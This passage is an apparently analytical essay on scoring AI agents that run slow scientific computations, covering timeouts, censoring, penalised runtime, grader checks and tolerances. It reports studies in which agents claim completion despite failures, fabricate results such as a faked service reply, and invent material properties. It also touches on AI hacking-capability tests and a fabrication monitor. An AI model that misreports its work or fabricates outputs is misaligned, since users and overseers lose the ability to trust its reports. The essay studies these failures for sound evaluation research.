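The closest evidence comes from the OWE-Bench task in which agents train a small language model to handle longer texts. Halving the available time lowered scores by 18 points on that task, compared with 1 point on the satellite image task. Slow training jobs are a plausible reason for the larger drop, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

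Showing agents the remaining time might help. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a study of negotiation between models, updates on the time left often improved the results, while repeating the original deadline did not reliably do so. Some models did worse when told to keep track of the time themselves. The benefit may not carry over to agents that run long computations, because negotiating agents don't have to wait for a cluster. A countdown would at least let an agent see that a 25-minute simulation can't finish in the ten minutes it has left.

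## How should a run that hits the limit be counted?

Some runs will reach the limit even when an agent plans well, and the evaluator has to decide how they affect the score. Suppose an agent finishes 80 of 100 runs, with 55 correct results and 25 wrong ones, and the harness stops the other 20 at the limit. Two of the stopped runs left files that would pass the grader. These 100 runs can produce four different scores.

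| What the evaluator does | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts timed-out runs as failures | 55 of 100 | 55% |
| Grades whatever the timed-out runs left | 57 of 100 | 57% |
| Leaves timed-out runs out | 55 of 80 | 68.75% |
| Accepts any response in time (the response rule) | 80 of 100 | 80% |

With unlimited time, the correct rate could be anywhere from 55% to 75%, assuming the finished runs keep their results and each timed-out run could succeed or fail. The lower end is 55% rather than 57% because an agent that keeps working can break files that already pass. The response rule's 80% is above this range because it includes 25 answers that are wrong however long the evaluator waits. The 68.75% figure is within the range, but it matches the unlimited-time rate only if the timed-out runs would have succeeded as often as the finished ones. Hard tasks tend to take longer, so 68.75% is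 probably too high.

### What benchmarks do with timed-out runs

Terminal-Bench gives credit for the work a run leaves behind when it times out, and 11.8% of its timeouts pass. Giving this credit makes sense when the run produces files that a user could collect, but the user can't tell which ones are good. In the example, a finished run is right 69% of the time and an abandoned one 10% of the time.

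*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It gives agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes to build a prediction model for a data-science competition. If an agent overruns by more than a small grace period, the harness marks the run as a timeout even if a submission file exists. In a 4-minute run, for example, an agent that saves a good submission in the third minute gets no credit if it is still trying to improve it when the grace period ends. It would have received credit if it had stopped after saving the file.

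Yet these timeouts do not lower a model's reported performance. For each competition and time limit, Pinchuk reports the median of the first five successful runs, and includes only models that reached five successes in each of the 12 combinations. Success rates appear separately. The main ranking therefore compares only successful runs, even though the rule for each run is strict.

Another option is to run the task again. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EVERYDAY BENCH*, tested 23 agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning trips, and allowed 3,000 seconds for each turn of the conversation. If a timeout or execution failure interrupted an attempt, they excluded it and retried until one finished cleanly. Their scores measure the quality of finished work, but not how often a user would have to start again.

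Retrying timed-out runs can give a different score from leaving them out. Suppose the 100 runs in the example cover ten tasks, with ten runs each. On the five easy tasks, 45 runs are right and 5 are wrong. On the five hard ones, 10 are right, 20 are wrong and 20 time out. Leaving out the timeouts gives 68.75%, but easy tasks then account for 50 of the 80 runs. Retrying every timed-out run until it finishes would bring the hard tasks back to half of the runs. The expected score is the average of 90% on the easy tasks and 33% on the hard ones, or about 62%.

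Retries also take time that the score leaves out. Suppose the limit is 50 minutes and a finished attempt takes 20. If an agent times out on one attempt in five, a user waits 32.5 minutes on average for a finished result. If another agent times out on four in five, the average wait is 220 minutes, although the two agents could have the same score. Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms have a measure that accounts for retries. *On the statistical evaluation of algorithmic's computational experimentation with infeasible solutions* (2019) describes it as the expected number of evaluations an algorithm needs to reach its target for the first time.

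In *Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026), a run that reached the maximum number of calls could still count as successful. The agents' task was to find a rare signal in simulated particle collisions, and each of four OpenAI models was run 16 times. A successful run had to report the requested values and submit a valid file of scores, but the agent did not have to close the project itself. The paper reports results only for successful runs.

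GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 succeeded in all 16 runs, o4-mini in 14 and GPT-4o in only 5. GPT-4o's best selections made the signal stand out 1.28 times as clearly on average, compared with 4.46 times for GPT-5. GPT-4o's average leaves out the 11 runs that gave no usable result. Counting each of those as no improvement, a factor of 1, would lower the average to 1.09 without changing the order of the models. Nine of GPT-4o's 16 runs had a badly formatted score file, so the physics in some of them may have been sound.

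Leaving runs out can also reverse a ranking. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. The agents had to run a simulator called PHREEQC, read its output and save the letter of the right answer, all within 24 steps. Zhang and colleagues counted every missing answer as wrong. Gemini 3 Flash answered 47 questions correctly, or 23.5%, the lowest score of six models. It ran out of steps on 117 questions and gave no readable answer on 33 others for other reasons. Leaving out the 117 would raise its score to 57%, and leaving out all 150 would raise it to 94%, above the 84% scored by the best of the other models.

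### What a stopped run still shows

When a run hits the limit, we know it needed more time to finish, but not how much more. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The term comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends while some patients are still alive.

If every run has the same limit, the share of runs that are correct by that limit needs no special method. It is 55 out of 100 in the example. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, calculated the share at each moment for 15 models on 85 tasks that involved repairing or completing scientific code, with a limit of one hour. For N tasks, with K runs on each, the share correct by time b is

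share(b) = (1/N) × sum over tasks of (runs correct by time b ÷ K)

K can differ between tasks because the formula first averages the runs within each task. In runs with a one-hour limit, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks after ten minutes, and Claude Fable 5.1 had solved 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes and finished at 67.1%, compared with 63.1% for Astra.

Special methods are useful when runs are cut off at different times. Suppose the evaluator plans 100 one-hour runs. After ten minutes, 20 have ended correctly, 10 have ended wrongly and 70 are still going. A power cut stops 35 of the 70. Of the 35 that continue, 14 end correctly within the hour, 7 end wrongly and 14 reach the limit.

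Counting the interrupted runs as failures gives 34%, which blames the agent for the power cut. Leaving them out gives 34 of 65, or 52%. This is too high, because the power cut removed only runs that were still going after ten minutes and none of the early successes. A better estimate starts with the 20% that were correct by then and adds the later successes. Of the runs that continued, 14 of 35, or 40%, ended correctly, so the evaluator assumes the same for all 70:

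20% + 70% × 40% = 48%

This is a cumulative-incidence estimate, the estimated share of runs that reach one particular ending by a given time. A related method, which Kaplan and Meier published in 1958, estimates the share of runs that are still going. Each time runs end, it multiplies the previous estimate by the fraction of the remaining runs that did not end. In this example, it gives 70% after ten minutes and 70% × 14/35 = 28% after an hour. The other 72% is the 48% that end correctly plus the 24% that end wrongly.

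*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan-Meier curves to show how many steps agents took before making a claim that ended the episode. Because every episode had the same limit of 20 steps, the curves are identical to the plain share of agents that had not yet made a claim at each step. They display the data conveniently but don't correct for runs that hit the limit.

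A wrong final answer needs to be treated differently from a timeout, because a timed-out run might have succeeded later but a run that has ended with a wrong answer cannot. In survival analysis, the wrong answer is a competing event. Treating it as censored assumes that the run could still have succeeded. Suppose that in the first example all 25 wrong answers arrive by minute five, and all 55 correct ones arrive at minute eight. A Kaplan-Meier calculation that treats the wrong answers as censored divides the 55 successes by the 75 runs still going, which gives a success rate of 73%, even though only 55 of the 100 runs succeeded.

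### Adding a penalty to the running time

Evaluators of solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical or mathematical problems, often want one number that covers both speed and timeouts. A plain average of the running times doesn't work, because a run that never finished has no running time. *ParamILS* (2014), a paper on tuning the settings of such programs automatically, defines the penalised average runtime. It counts each unsuccessful run as if it had taken a fixed multiple of the limit. With limit L and penalty factor k,

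PAR-k = (total time of the solved runs + k × L × number of unsolved runs) ÷ number of runs

The median would also avoid the problem of missing times, but it doesn't reflect how slow the slowest runs are. In preliminary experiments for *ParamILS*, choosing settings by median time led to programs that timed out on a large share of problems, though always fewer than half of them.

*AutoSAT* (2024) gives an example with a limit of 100 seconds. The solver takes 80 seconds on one problem, would take 120 on another, and fails on a third. If each unsolved problem counts as twice the limit, the average is (80 + 200 + 200) ÷ 3 = 160 seconds. The 2021 SAT Competition, a contest for solvers of logical formulas, also counted unsolved problems as twice the limit.

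The penalty factor is arbitrary, as *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) points out, and it can determine which agent ranks higher. Suppose the limit is ten minutes, and a slow agent solves nine out of ten tasks in eight minutes each, while a fast agent solves eight out of ten in one minute each.

| | Slow agent, 9 of 10 solved | Fast agent, 8 of 10 solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAR-2 | 9.2 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
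| PAR-10 | 17.2 minutes | 20.8 minutes |

Lower scores are better, so the fast agent wins with a penalty factor of 2 and loses with a factor of 10. The penalty also matters when choosing a solver for a new problem. *Run2Survive* (2020) shows that the solver with the lowest expected running time can be a bad choice under PAR-10 if it is more likely to time out.

Evaluators can check whether the penalty factor matters by trying several. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares three methods on 240 problems with a limit of 300 seconds, and the methods rank in the same order with factors of 1, 2 and 10. The weakest method timed out on 151 problems, each of which counts as 3,000 seconds under PAR-10. The problems it solved contribute only about 7 seconds to its PAR-10 score of 1,895 seconds, so the score depends almost entirely on the number of timeouts.

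The penalised average can also improve just because the evaluator sets a longer limit. Under PAR-2, a 12-minute job counts as 20 minutes if the limit is 10 minutes, but as 12 if the limit is 15. Scores from evaluations with different limits are therefore not comparable.

Agents can also finish with wrong answers, and PAR-2 depends on how those runs are counted. Suppose that in the 100-run example the limit is ten minutes, the correct runs take four minutes on average and the wrong ones take two. If wrong answers count as unsolved, PAR-2 is 11.2 minutes. If every finished run counts at its actual time, PAR-2 is 6.7 minutes, and an agent could lower it further by guessing immediately. The measure is therefore safe only if the grader checks the answers first.

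### When the equipment fails

Leaving out a run is easiest to justify when its failure had nothing to do with the agent or the task. If an expired password stops a run before the agent receives its instructions, the run contains no information about the agent. *Benchmarks as Software* filtered out about 27% of Terminal-Bench runs, which had ended in failures such as crashed test environments, provider interruptions and authentication errors.

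If an agent passes 60% of the runs that remain after such a filter, its pass rate over all the original runs could be anywhere from 44%, if every removed run would have failed, to 71%, if every one would have passed. The removed runs are probably more like the others than in either extreme case, especially if most failed before the agent started. But the filter could easily account for a difference of a few points between two agents.

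Excluding crashed runs hides failures when harder tasks are more likely to crash. Suppose an agent runs 80 small simulations, of which 60 are correct, and 20 large ones. The machine runs out of memory on 15 of the large simulations, and 2 of the other 5 are correct. The overall score is 62% if the crashes count as failures and 73% if they are excluded. For the large simulations alone, excluding the crashes raises the score from 10% to 40%.

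Whether the crashes are the agent's fault depends on how much memory the task needs. The agent has made a mistake if it builds a needlessly large grid, but not if it builds the right grid and the machine is too small. *Benchmarks as Software* ran each task's reference solution to check whether the task was feasible. On some tasks in the older version of Terminal-Bench, even the reference solution reached the memory or disk limit. If the reference solution fits comfortably and the agent's does not, the agent's choices are more likely to have caused the crash. In an audit of their tasks, Geng and colleagues instead classed all memory crashes as infrastructure failures and excluded them, but counted valid agent timeouts as failures.

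Even random faults end long runs more often than short ones. If each request to the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a provider error that ends the run, a run with 20 requests has a 2% chance of being lost and a run with 500 requests has a 39% chance. The provider is entirely responsible for these errors, but the remaining runs are still a biased sample, with too few long computations.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) has a more careful rule for its 555 customer-service tasks. It excludes infrastructure failures from the score, but counts a timeout as a failure if a person has verified that the agent was making no progress. It also reports "scored coverage", the share of scheduled tasks that received a valid grade, which was 100% for all 16 systems in the main comparison.

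Full coverage can also result from repeated runs. In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues changed the model that played the customer and reran the tasks that infrastructure errors had spoiled until each had a grade. With one of the simulated customers, they had to replace 285 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1,665 results (17%) and 114 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's (7%). Final coverage is 100% for both, so the difference appears only in the separate list of replacements. In another part of the experiment, 139 of the 149 replacements were needed because the simulated customer had timed out, which the agent clearly did not cause.

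### Why runs reach the limit

We can't tell from a timeout alone what the agent was doing. In Geng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8 Max used the full hour in 37.3% of its attempts. Claude Haiku never did, and its unsuccessful attempts lasted 7.7 minutes on average, but three quarters of all its attempts ended with code no better than the broken code it started with. Qwen was slow but often productive. Its success rate rose by 30 percentage points between minutes 20 and 60, so some of its timed-out runs may have been close to a solution.

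The cause was clearer for Gemini 3 Flash on the chemistry questions. It had a limit on steps rather than time, and it used many of its steps looking for the right part of the simulator's output. The tool returned only a table of contents, so the agent had to open each section separately, with a median of nine file reads per question. When Zhang and colleagues put up to 100,000 characters of output in the tool's reply, the median fell to two. The number of questions on which Gemini ran out of steps fell from 117 to 57, and its score doubled to 47%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered hardly changed, from 94% to 92%, which suggests that the limit had mostly tested how efficiently Gemini could find information in a long file.

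More time would probably not have helped one agent that Banerjee and colleagues describe from an earlier test, which was not part of their main comparison. A simulated customer asked about the status of an order, and the agent, which ran on Grok 4.6, asked for a PIN that the task did not require. The simulated customer invented one, and the agent tried to log in with it 18 times, failing each time. During this loop, the agent also looked up the order and learned that it had been delivered, but it kept asking for the PIN and never told the customer before the run reached its ten-minute limit. The test setup was also partly at fault, because the simulated customer should not have supplied a PIN that did not exist.

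These differences also matter when developers train a model on the results. Geng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to make a small Qwen model better at repairing scientific code. For each task, the training compared eight attempts and made the model less likely to repeat those that scored below their average. An attempt that reached the limit on turns or text scored zero, even if the agent had been making good progress.

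The model learned to write less text per turn, eventually less than a third as much as at the start. Its reward rose at first and then fell below the starting level. The shorter turns made it run out of turns more often, which made the problem worse. Geng and colleagues then kept the interrupted attempts in the group average but stopped training on their text. With this change, the average reward on 14 unseen repair tasks for a plasma simulator rose from 0.36 to 0.86, and the share of training attempts that hit a limit fell from 39.5% to 6.6%. They still count such attempts as failures when they compare finished models, which is reasonable because a user who has only an hour gets no repaired code from an attempt that doesn't finish in that time.

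## How often is a finished computation correct, and do agents report failures?

A run that finishes within the limit can still give a wrong result, and how many wrong results the grader catches depends on how thoroughly it checks. Suppose a scientist asks an agent to simulate a steel plate and report the temperature at its centre ten minutes after a heater warms one edge to 300 °C. The grader could check six things about the simulation.

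| Check | A run that passes this check and fails the next |
|---|---|
| The job started | The solver starts, but the job reaches the cluster's time limit after three simulated minutes. |
| The job ended normally | The solver exits without an error, but the agent never switched on the option that saves the temperatures. |
| The output files exist | The file contains temperatures, but the solver ran out of iterations and saved its last rough estimate. |
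| The numerical method converged | The solver solved its equations accurately, but the agent entered the heat conductivity of copper. |
| The set-up matches the request | The material, size and heating are right, but the grid is so coarse that the result is 12 degrees off, and the scientist allows 2. |
| The value lies within tolerance of a reference | (passes every check) |

A grader can use the scheduler's records and a list of files to check that the job started, ended and left output. Checking the set-up requires comparing the input files with the request, and checking the computed value requires an answer the grader already trusts. Many graders therefore skip one or both of these checks. A command that returns success without doing anything can even pass the check that the job ended.

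"Converged" can mean several things. A solver has converged when further iterations barely change its solution on a given grid. The result has converged in a stronger sense when a finer grid barely changes it either. In simulations of random motion, an average has converged when a longer simulation barely changes it. The solver's log normally covers only the iterations, so the coarse simulation of the steel plate looks fine in the log.

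### Completed workflows and correct values

*LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored several of these checks separately. Its agents set up calculations in density functional theory, which computes the properties of materials from the quantum mechanics of their electrons. These calculations often have linked stages. For example, one stage computes and saves the density of electrons in a crystal, and the next uses it to find which energies the electrons can have.

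Each run received three scores:

- "Output produced" means that the expected result files exist.
- "Workflow complete" means that all the stages are there and correctly linked.
- "Passed checks" means that the requested value also lies within a preset tolerance of a reference.

If the second stage does not use the saved density, a run can produce all its output files without completing the workflow. A run that links the stages but calculates the wrong electron energies completes the workflow but fails the final checks.

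The full system scored 44 out of 44 on all three measures with each of three models. Each model attempted each case only once, and the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score on 44 cases extends down to 92%.

Gaps appeared when Vegh and colleagues removed parts of the system. They tested these versions with GPT-5.4 mini on 23 of the cases, chosen to be harder than average, and ran each case three times.

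| Version | Completed | Passed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 100% |
| No written plan of the stages | 91.3% | 87.0% |
| No solver documentation | 88.4% | 84.1% |
| No repairs before the solver runs | 84.1% | 79.7% |
| Repairs only after the solver fails | 76.8% | 71.0% |
| No automatic check of the input files | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Model alone, with documentation | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The paper calls the middle column "operational completion", which probably corresponds to "workflow complete". In every version with one component removed, only three or four of the 69 runs completed and then failed the final checks. For instance, when the agent made repairs only after the solver failed, 53 runs completed and 49 of them were right, so a grader that accepted every completed run would have been correct about 92% of them. For the LAMMPS scripts that computed the copper vacancy energy,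 accepting every completed run was correct only 8 times out of 15.

The difference probably comes from the kind of mistake. In these multi-stage calculations, agents tend to leave out a stage or invent an input option, so the run fails to complete. The copper scripts contained only valid commands but subtracted the wrong energy. A completion criterion that also requires correct links between the stages, as "workflow complete" does, catches some errors that would otherwise show up only as wrong values.

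The timing of the check also matters for slow jobs. Before starting the solver, the full system compares the input files with the solver's rules and with the plan, and the agent repairs whatever fails. The version that waited for the solver to fail rescued only 5 of the 14 runs it tried to repair, and used about twice as many tokens per correct result. In a six-hour job, finding a missing file beforehand also saves the six hours.

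An agent may reach a correct value without following the request. Vegh and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 mini to write all the inputs for another solver, VASP, in one attempt. A few of the multi-stage calculations ran, but only because the model had set every stage to start from scratch instead of reusing the saved density. Such a run might still produce the right number, but it would use more computing time.

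### Valid simulations in unfinished studies

Scientists usually want several results from one simulation, and some results need far more simulated time than others. *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to compare three liquid electrolytes for lithium batteries. For each liquid, the agent had to build a model of about 50,000 atoms, simulate their motion, and calculate properties ranging from density to electrical conductivity. The agent could use up to 100 nanoseconds of simulated time per liquid, including failed attempts.

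Eight combinations of model and harness each carried out one complete study. All 24 simulations were valid, but none of the eight studies met all the scientific requirements. Five left out required results, and two contained an error in a formula or the code. The best study, by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, used valid methods but did not simulate enough motion to support some of its results.

The same model and harness produced two more studies. Across the three, the agent kept 5, 2 and 20 nanoseconds of simulation for analysis. All three studies agreed on which molecules tend to surround the lithium ions, but for one of the liquids, the second study's estimate of how fast lithium ions diffuse was 11.6 times as high as the first's. Each study's simulation was valid, so someone who saw only one study would not have known about the discrepancy.

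The agents often listed what was missing and still declared success. MiniMax M3 named four groups of required analyses as unresolved, then gave its study the status "valid_study_clean". Sol ended all three of its studies by claiming success, although required analyses of electrical transport were still unresolved. Three grading items covered what the agent did about the problems and whether its final claim matched the evidence. Seven of the eight studies scored zero on all three items, and the other received half marks.

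Agents also mistook a wrong method for a lack of data. In one study, DeepSeek V4 Flash used a formula meant for differently defined quantities to combine its numbers. It reported that two of the three affected results needed more simulation and that the third had converged. More simulation would have made the results more stable without correcting the error.

These grades involve a good deal of judgement. A language model made the first assessment and experts confirmed it. Wu and colleagues set the main requirements in advance but worked out many of the detailed criteria after seeing the agents' files. This is hard to avoid when agents can choose their own methods, but it makes the exact scores less reliable than the finding that no study was complete.

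### What a 97.8% success rate counts

Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen (2026) report in *PDE-Agents* that their system for simulating heat flow succeeded in 1,339 of 1,369 runs (97.8%). They took these numbers from the system's database of simulations. The paper does not define success for these runs, but the failures it describes involve invalid boundary conditions, grids too large for the available memory, and solutions that diverged. Success therefore probably means that the solver finished without an error.

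The 97.8% success rate also only partly reflects the agents' work, because a script launched 805 of the runs to work through a range of settings. Even if all 30 failures were among the other 564 runs, 94.7% of those would have succeeded, so the script did not inflate the rate by much. The rate is similar when counted by task instead of by run. The agents succeeded on 95.7% of simulation tasks, 85.4% at the first attempt and 10.3% after a retry. The average simulation took 2.5 seconds, so these results don't show how the agents would handle slow jobs.

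Adhikari and colleagues tested the solver's accuracy on three problems with known exact solutions. In two of them, halving the width of the grid cells reduced the error to about a quarter, as theory predicts, and in the third the error was negligible. These are good tests of the solver, but they don't test whether an agent gave it the right problem, and the paper doesn't report checking this for the 1,369 runs.

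A separate study of 50 tasks did examine what the agents entered. Ten of the tasks involved fictional materials whose properties appeared only in the system's knowledge base. Without access to the knowledge base, the agent completed all ten tasks with invented properties. One material, Pyrathane, has a heat conductivity of 312 watts per metre-kelvin, but the agent used values between 0.15 and 0.35. In one simulation, the material reached 2,949 kelvin when the correct maximum was 2,000. It became hotter than it had been at the start, which is physically impossible.

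The best version with the knowledge base also completed all ten tasks, so the success rate was 100% with or without it. But the accuracy of the material properties, where 1 is perfect, was 0.34 without the knowledge base and 1.00 with it. In a smaller test, writing the correct properties into the request also gave 1.00. When the agent lacked the correct properties, it made them up instead of stopping.

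Adhikari and colleagues repeated seven of the simulations with the correct properties instead of the invented ones, and in three of them the temperatures stayed the same. When the edges of a uniform body stay at fixed temperatures and nothing heats it from inside, its final temperatures do not depend on how well it conducts heat. A grader that checked only the temperatures would pass these three runs, but the invented conductivity would give a wrong answer if the user asked how quickly the body warms up.

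Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, used stricter checks on some of their engineering simulations. The agents' most common failure was producing a complete case that did not pass the later check. These failures include simulations that diverged and simulations that produced wrong flow fields, which the paper does not count separately. A rule that required only a finished run would have accepted at least some of them.

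The benchmarks in their study have very different rules, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show.

| Benchmark | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2FOAM | 21 | the simulation runs to convergence | 100% |
| MCP-SIM | 12 | the simulation runs to convergence | 100% |
| FoamBench | 110 | the flow fields are close to a reference | 96.4% |
| FEABench | 15 | the requested value is within 10% of a reference | 33.3% |

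The tasks differ too, so the stricter rules may explain only part of the drop. FoamBench allows a more direct comparison, because Shi and Zhang also had a language model judge whether each case had run properly. For some agents, the score from this judge differed from the score based on the flow fields by about 20 points.

The 96.4% success rate on FoamBench shows that agents can get most finished simulations right. Its cases are adapted from the solver's official tutorials, and the agent had to read the relevant tutorial before it started. Without the tutorials, the success rate was 80.9%. Some errors occurred because an agent copied every setting from a tutorial and overlooked a condition in the request.

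### Reports of completion

A wrong result does less damage if the agent warns the user about it. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) compares what coding agents reported with what they achieved. Each of the 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 steps, such as building an interpreter for one version of a programming language and then upgrading it version by version. The agent has two to four hours for each step and continues from its own earlier code. Nine models attempted every task four times.

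The time limit was rarely the problem, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of it. With six of the nine models, the typical failed step used about a quarter to a third of the available time. More time might still have helped, because some agents work more thoroughly with a later deadline, but Zeng and colleagues did not vary the limit. On Terminal-Bench at its normal limits, by contrast, timeouts ended more than half of the failed runs.

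They then classified a sample of 2,157 final reports. The results for failed steps were:

| The agent's final report | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Reports the step as complete and names no shortcoming | 52% |
| Names failing checks or missing features | 26% |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

Agents also claimed completion without reservations in 73% of the steps they passed. Since 65% of all steps failed, these rates show how far a user could trust the claim:

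- failed steps with a claim of completion: 65% × 52% = 34% of all steps
- passed steps with a claim of completion: 35% × 73% = 26% of all steps

An evaluator who counted these claims as successes would report a success rate of about 59%, when the true rate was 35%. Of the claims, 57% were wrong, which is not far below the 65% failure rate for all steps.

Models differed widely in how reliably they reported failures. Steps that Claude Opus 5.5 claimed to have completed had failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% of all its steps, so its claims were informative. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%, so its claims were almost uninformative. Opus 5.5 named a gap in 68% of its failed steps, Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, and every other model in 37% or fewer.

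The grading makes some of these claims look worse than they were. A step fails if any check fails, and most graders also test features from earlier steps, so an agent may have done the new work correctly but failed because of an earlier mistake. Agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a passed step, compared with 14% of those that followed a failed one.

Most of the false claims were probably sincere, in that the agent had tested its work and found nothing wrong. But it had often written the tests itself. If an agent misreads a specification, its tests contain the same misreading and the code passes them. In successful runs, agents more often compared their output with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program. Agents similarly overestimate their scores on hidden cases when they judge from the examples they can see.

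In other failed steps, the agent had evidence of the problem. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted this because its earlier code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. In another run, a checking tool flagged 11 problems in Fable 5.1's code, and the agent decided they were acceptable.

### Invented and simplified results

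When a computation fails, an agent can also fabricate the results. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers, and it lists fabricating data to meet the output format requirements among their recurring failures. The best system, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, scored 92% for delivering the required files and 21% for the accuracy of the data in them, so a complete set of files was weak evidence that the data were correct. No system scored above 90% on every part of any task. These models are several versions old, and newer ones may do much better.

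The invented material can be elaborate. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes a Qwen agent that had to send data to another language model for analysis but had no key for the service. The agent fabricated the service's reply, including a plausible message identifier and usage statistics, and then delivered a report as if the analysis had taken place, without mentioning the substitution. A grader that looked for a log of the call and a finished report would have found both.

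Work that an agent has simplified is harder to classify than results it has made up. An analysis of 10 real samples out of 100 may still be useful to someone who knows that the other 90 are missing. *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, separates agents that write dummy values from agents that analyse fewer samples than requested. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, has separate categories for experiments on very few samples and for agents that write the scripts but never run them.

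Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made one of the tools fail in a controlled way. Every task had another way to get the answer. An agent could find the correct answer, admit that it had none, or state a value that was wrong or unsupported. The table shows the results for three of the nine kinds of failure.

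| What the tool did | Correct answer | False value | Honest failure | False values as a share of all runs without a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned incomplete or altered data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| Timed out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Denied access | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |

Agents did better after a timeout partly because a second attempt worked half the time. They gave false values most often when the tool returned something that looked normal. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows of a table. Kaynar and colleagues call all such answers fabrications, but correctly adding up incomplete data is a different mistake from inventing a reply. It also needs a different remedy, which is to check that the data are complete.

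These tests used quick tool calls. A slow job can combine two of the failures, a timeout and partial output, because a simulation that reaches the cluster's time limit may leave an incomplete file. If the results carry over to slow jobs, an agent that reads only that file, like the agent that received half a table, would be much more likely to report a wrong number than an agent that had seen the timeout.

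DeepSeek V4 gave false values in 5.5% of all runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19%, although the two found the correct answer almost equally often. Even DeepSeek gave false values in 27% of the runs with incomplete or altered data. None of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026.

Kaynar and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a monitor. It combines a second language model, which checks for signs of trouble, with a program that searches the tools' output for the answer's main values. If none of them appears there, the agent has to revise its answer. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 46% to 56% of runs and false values fell from 17% to 11%. The program would still accept a value that the agent copied correctly from an incomplete file.

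### When the reference is wrong or missing

The final check in the table for the steel plate depends on the reference being right. In computational science, the reference is often another computation. A material's band gap, for example, is the range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The measured band gap of gallium nitride is about 3.4 electronvolts, but Vegh and colleagues accepted about 2.0 because the standard approximation in density functional theory gives that value. An agent that returns 2.0 has done the requested calculation correctly but has not given the true band gap. An agent that chose a more accurate method and returned 3.4 would fail the check.

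Software graders can also fail correct work. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's review of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, in which human annotators flagged 61% of the tasks because their tests might reject valid solutions. Such errors make agents look less capable than they are and make some accurate reports of success look false.

Graders also have to choose a tolerance. FEABench allows an error of 10%, while Mohanty and colleagues allowed 1% for the copper vacancy energy. The percentage error can depend on the units. If the right temperature is 27 °C and the agent reports 30 °C, the error is 11% in degrees Celsius but only 1% in kelvin (about 300 K and 303 K). For a whole flow field, graders usually average the error over all the points, so a simulation can pass even if it is badly wrong at the one hot spot an engineer cares about.

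Original research has no reference value to check the result against. Vegh and colleagues used their system to study a material that could help split water with sunlight, a small cluster of rhodium atoms on a semiconductor. No earlier study had used the same sequence of calculations. They could confirm that the system generated all 23 input files and linked the stages correctly, but these checks cover only the set-up. For two of the structures, the calculations showed no clear band gap. They treated this as a finding, but a grader that required a number would have recorded two failures.

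Wu and colleagues could grade the battery studies without reference values because they checked whether the methods and evidence supported each result. For example, the agent had to divide each simulation into four equal stretches of time and compare the results. If the diffusion rate in one stretch is five times the rate in the next, the simulation is too short, whatever the right answer is. This test cannot detect a wrong formula, which may give the same wrong number in all four stretches. Finding such errors in this study required experts who could read the analysis code and knew the correct formula.

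## How should the time limit and the success rule be chosen and reported?

The right time limit depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. A service test measures what users will get, so the run limit L should equal D, the time a user would wait. If a scientist needs the copper energy during a meeting, an agent that takes an hour has failed, and a ten-minute limit gives the correct result. A capability test measures what an agent can do with ample time, so a run that the harness stopped after ten minutes is weak evidence that the agent could not do the task.

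Short limits are most harmful in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, because they can make a model look safer than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one of these attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set the limit at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could do it.

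AISI also deliberately uses a tight limit to track how fast AI hacking skills improve. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. It measures the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Without the cap, the strongest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. However, the cap understates what these models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the cap, and it solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the cap.

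A score from a test of progress can therefore mislead someone who wants to know how dangerous models are now. The estimated horizon of the leading models rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours when they are given 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. The larger budget also makes the estimated trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

### Multiples of a known running time

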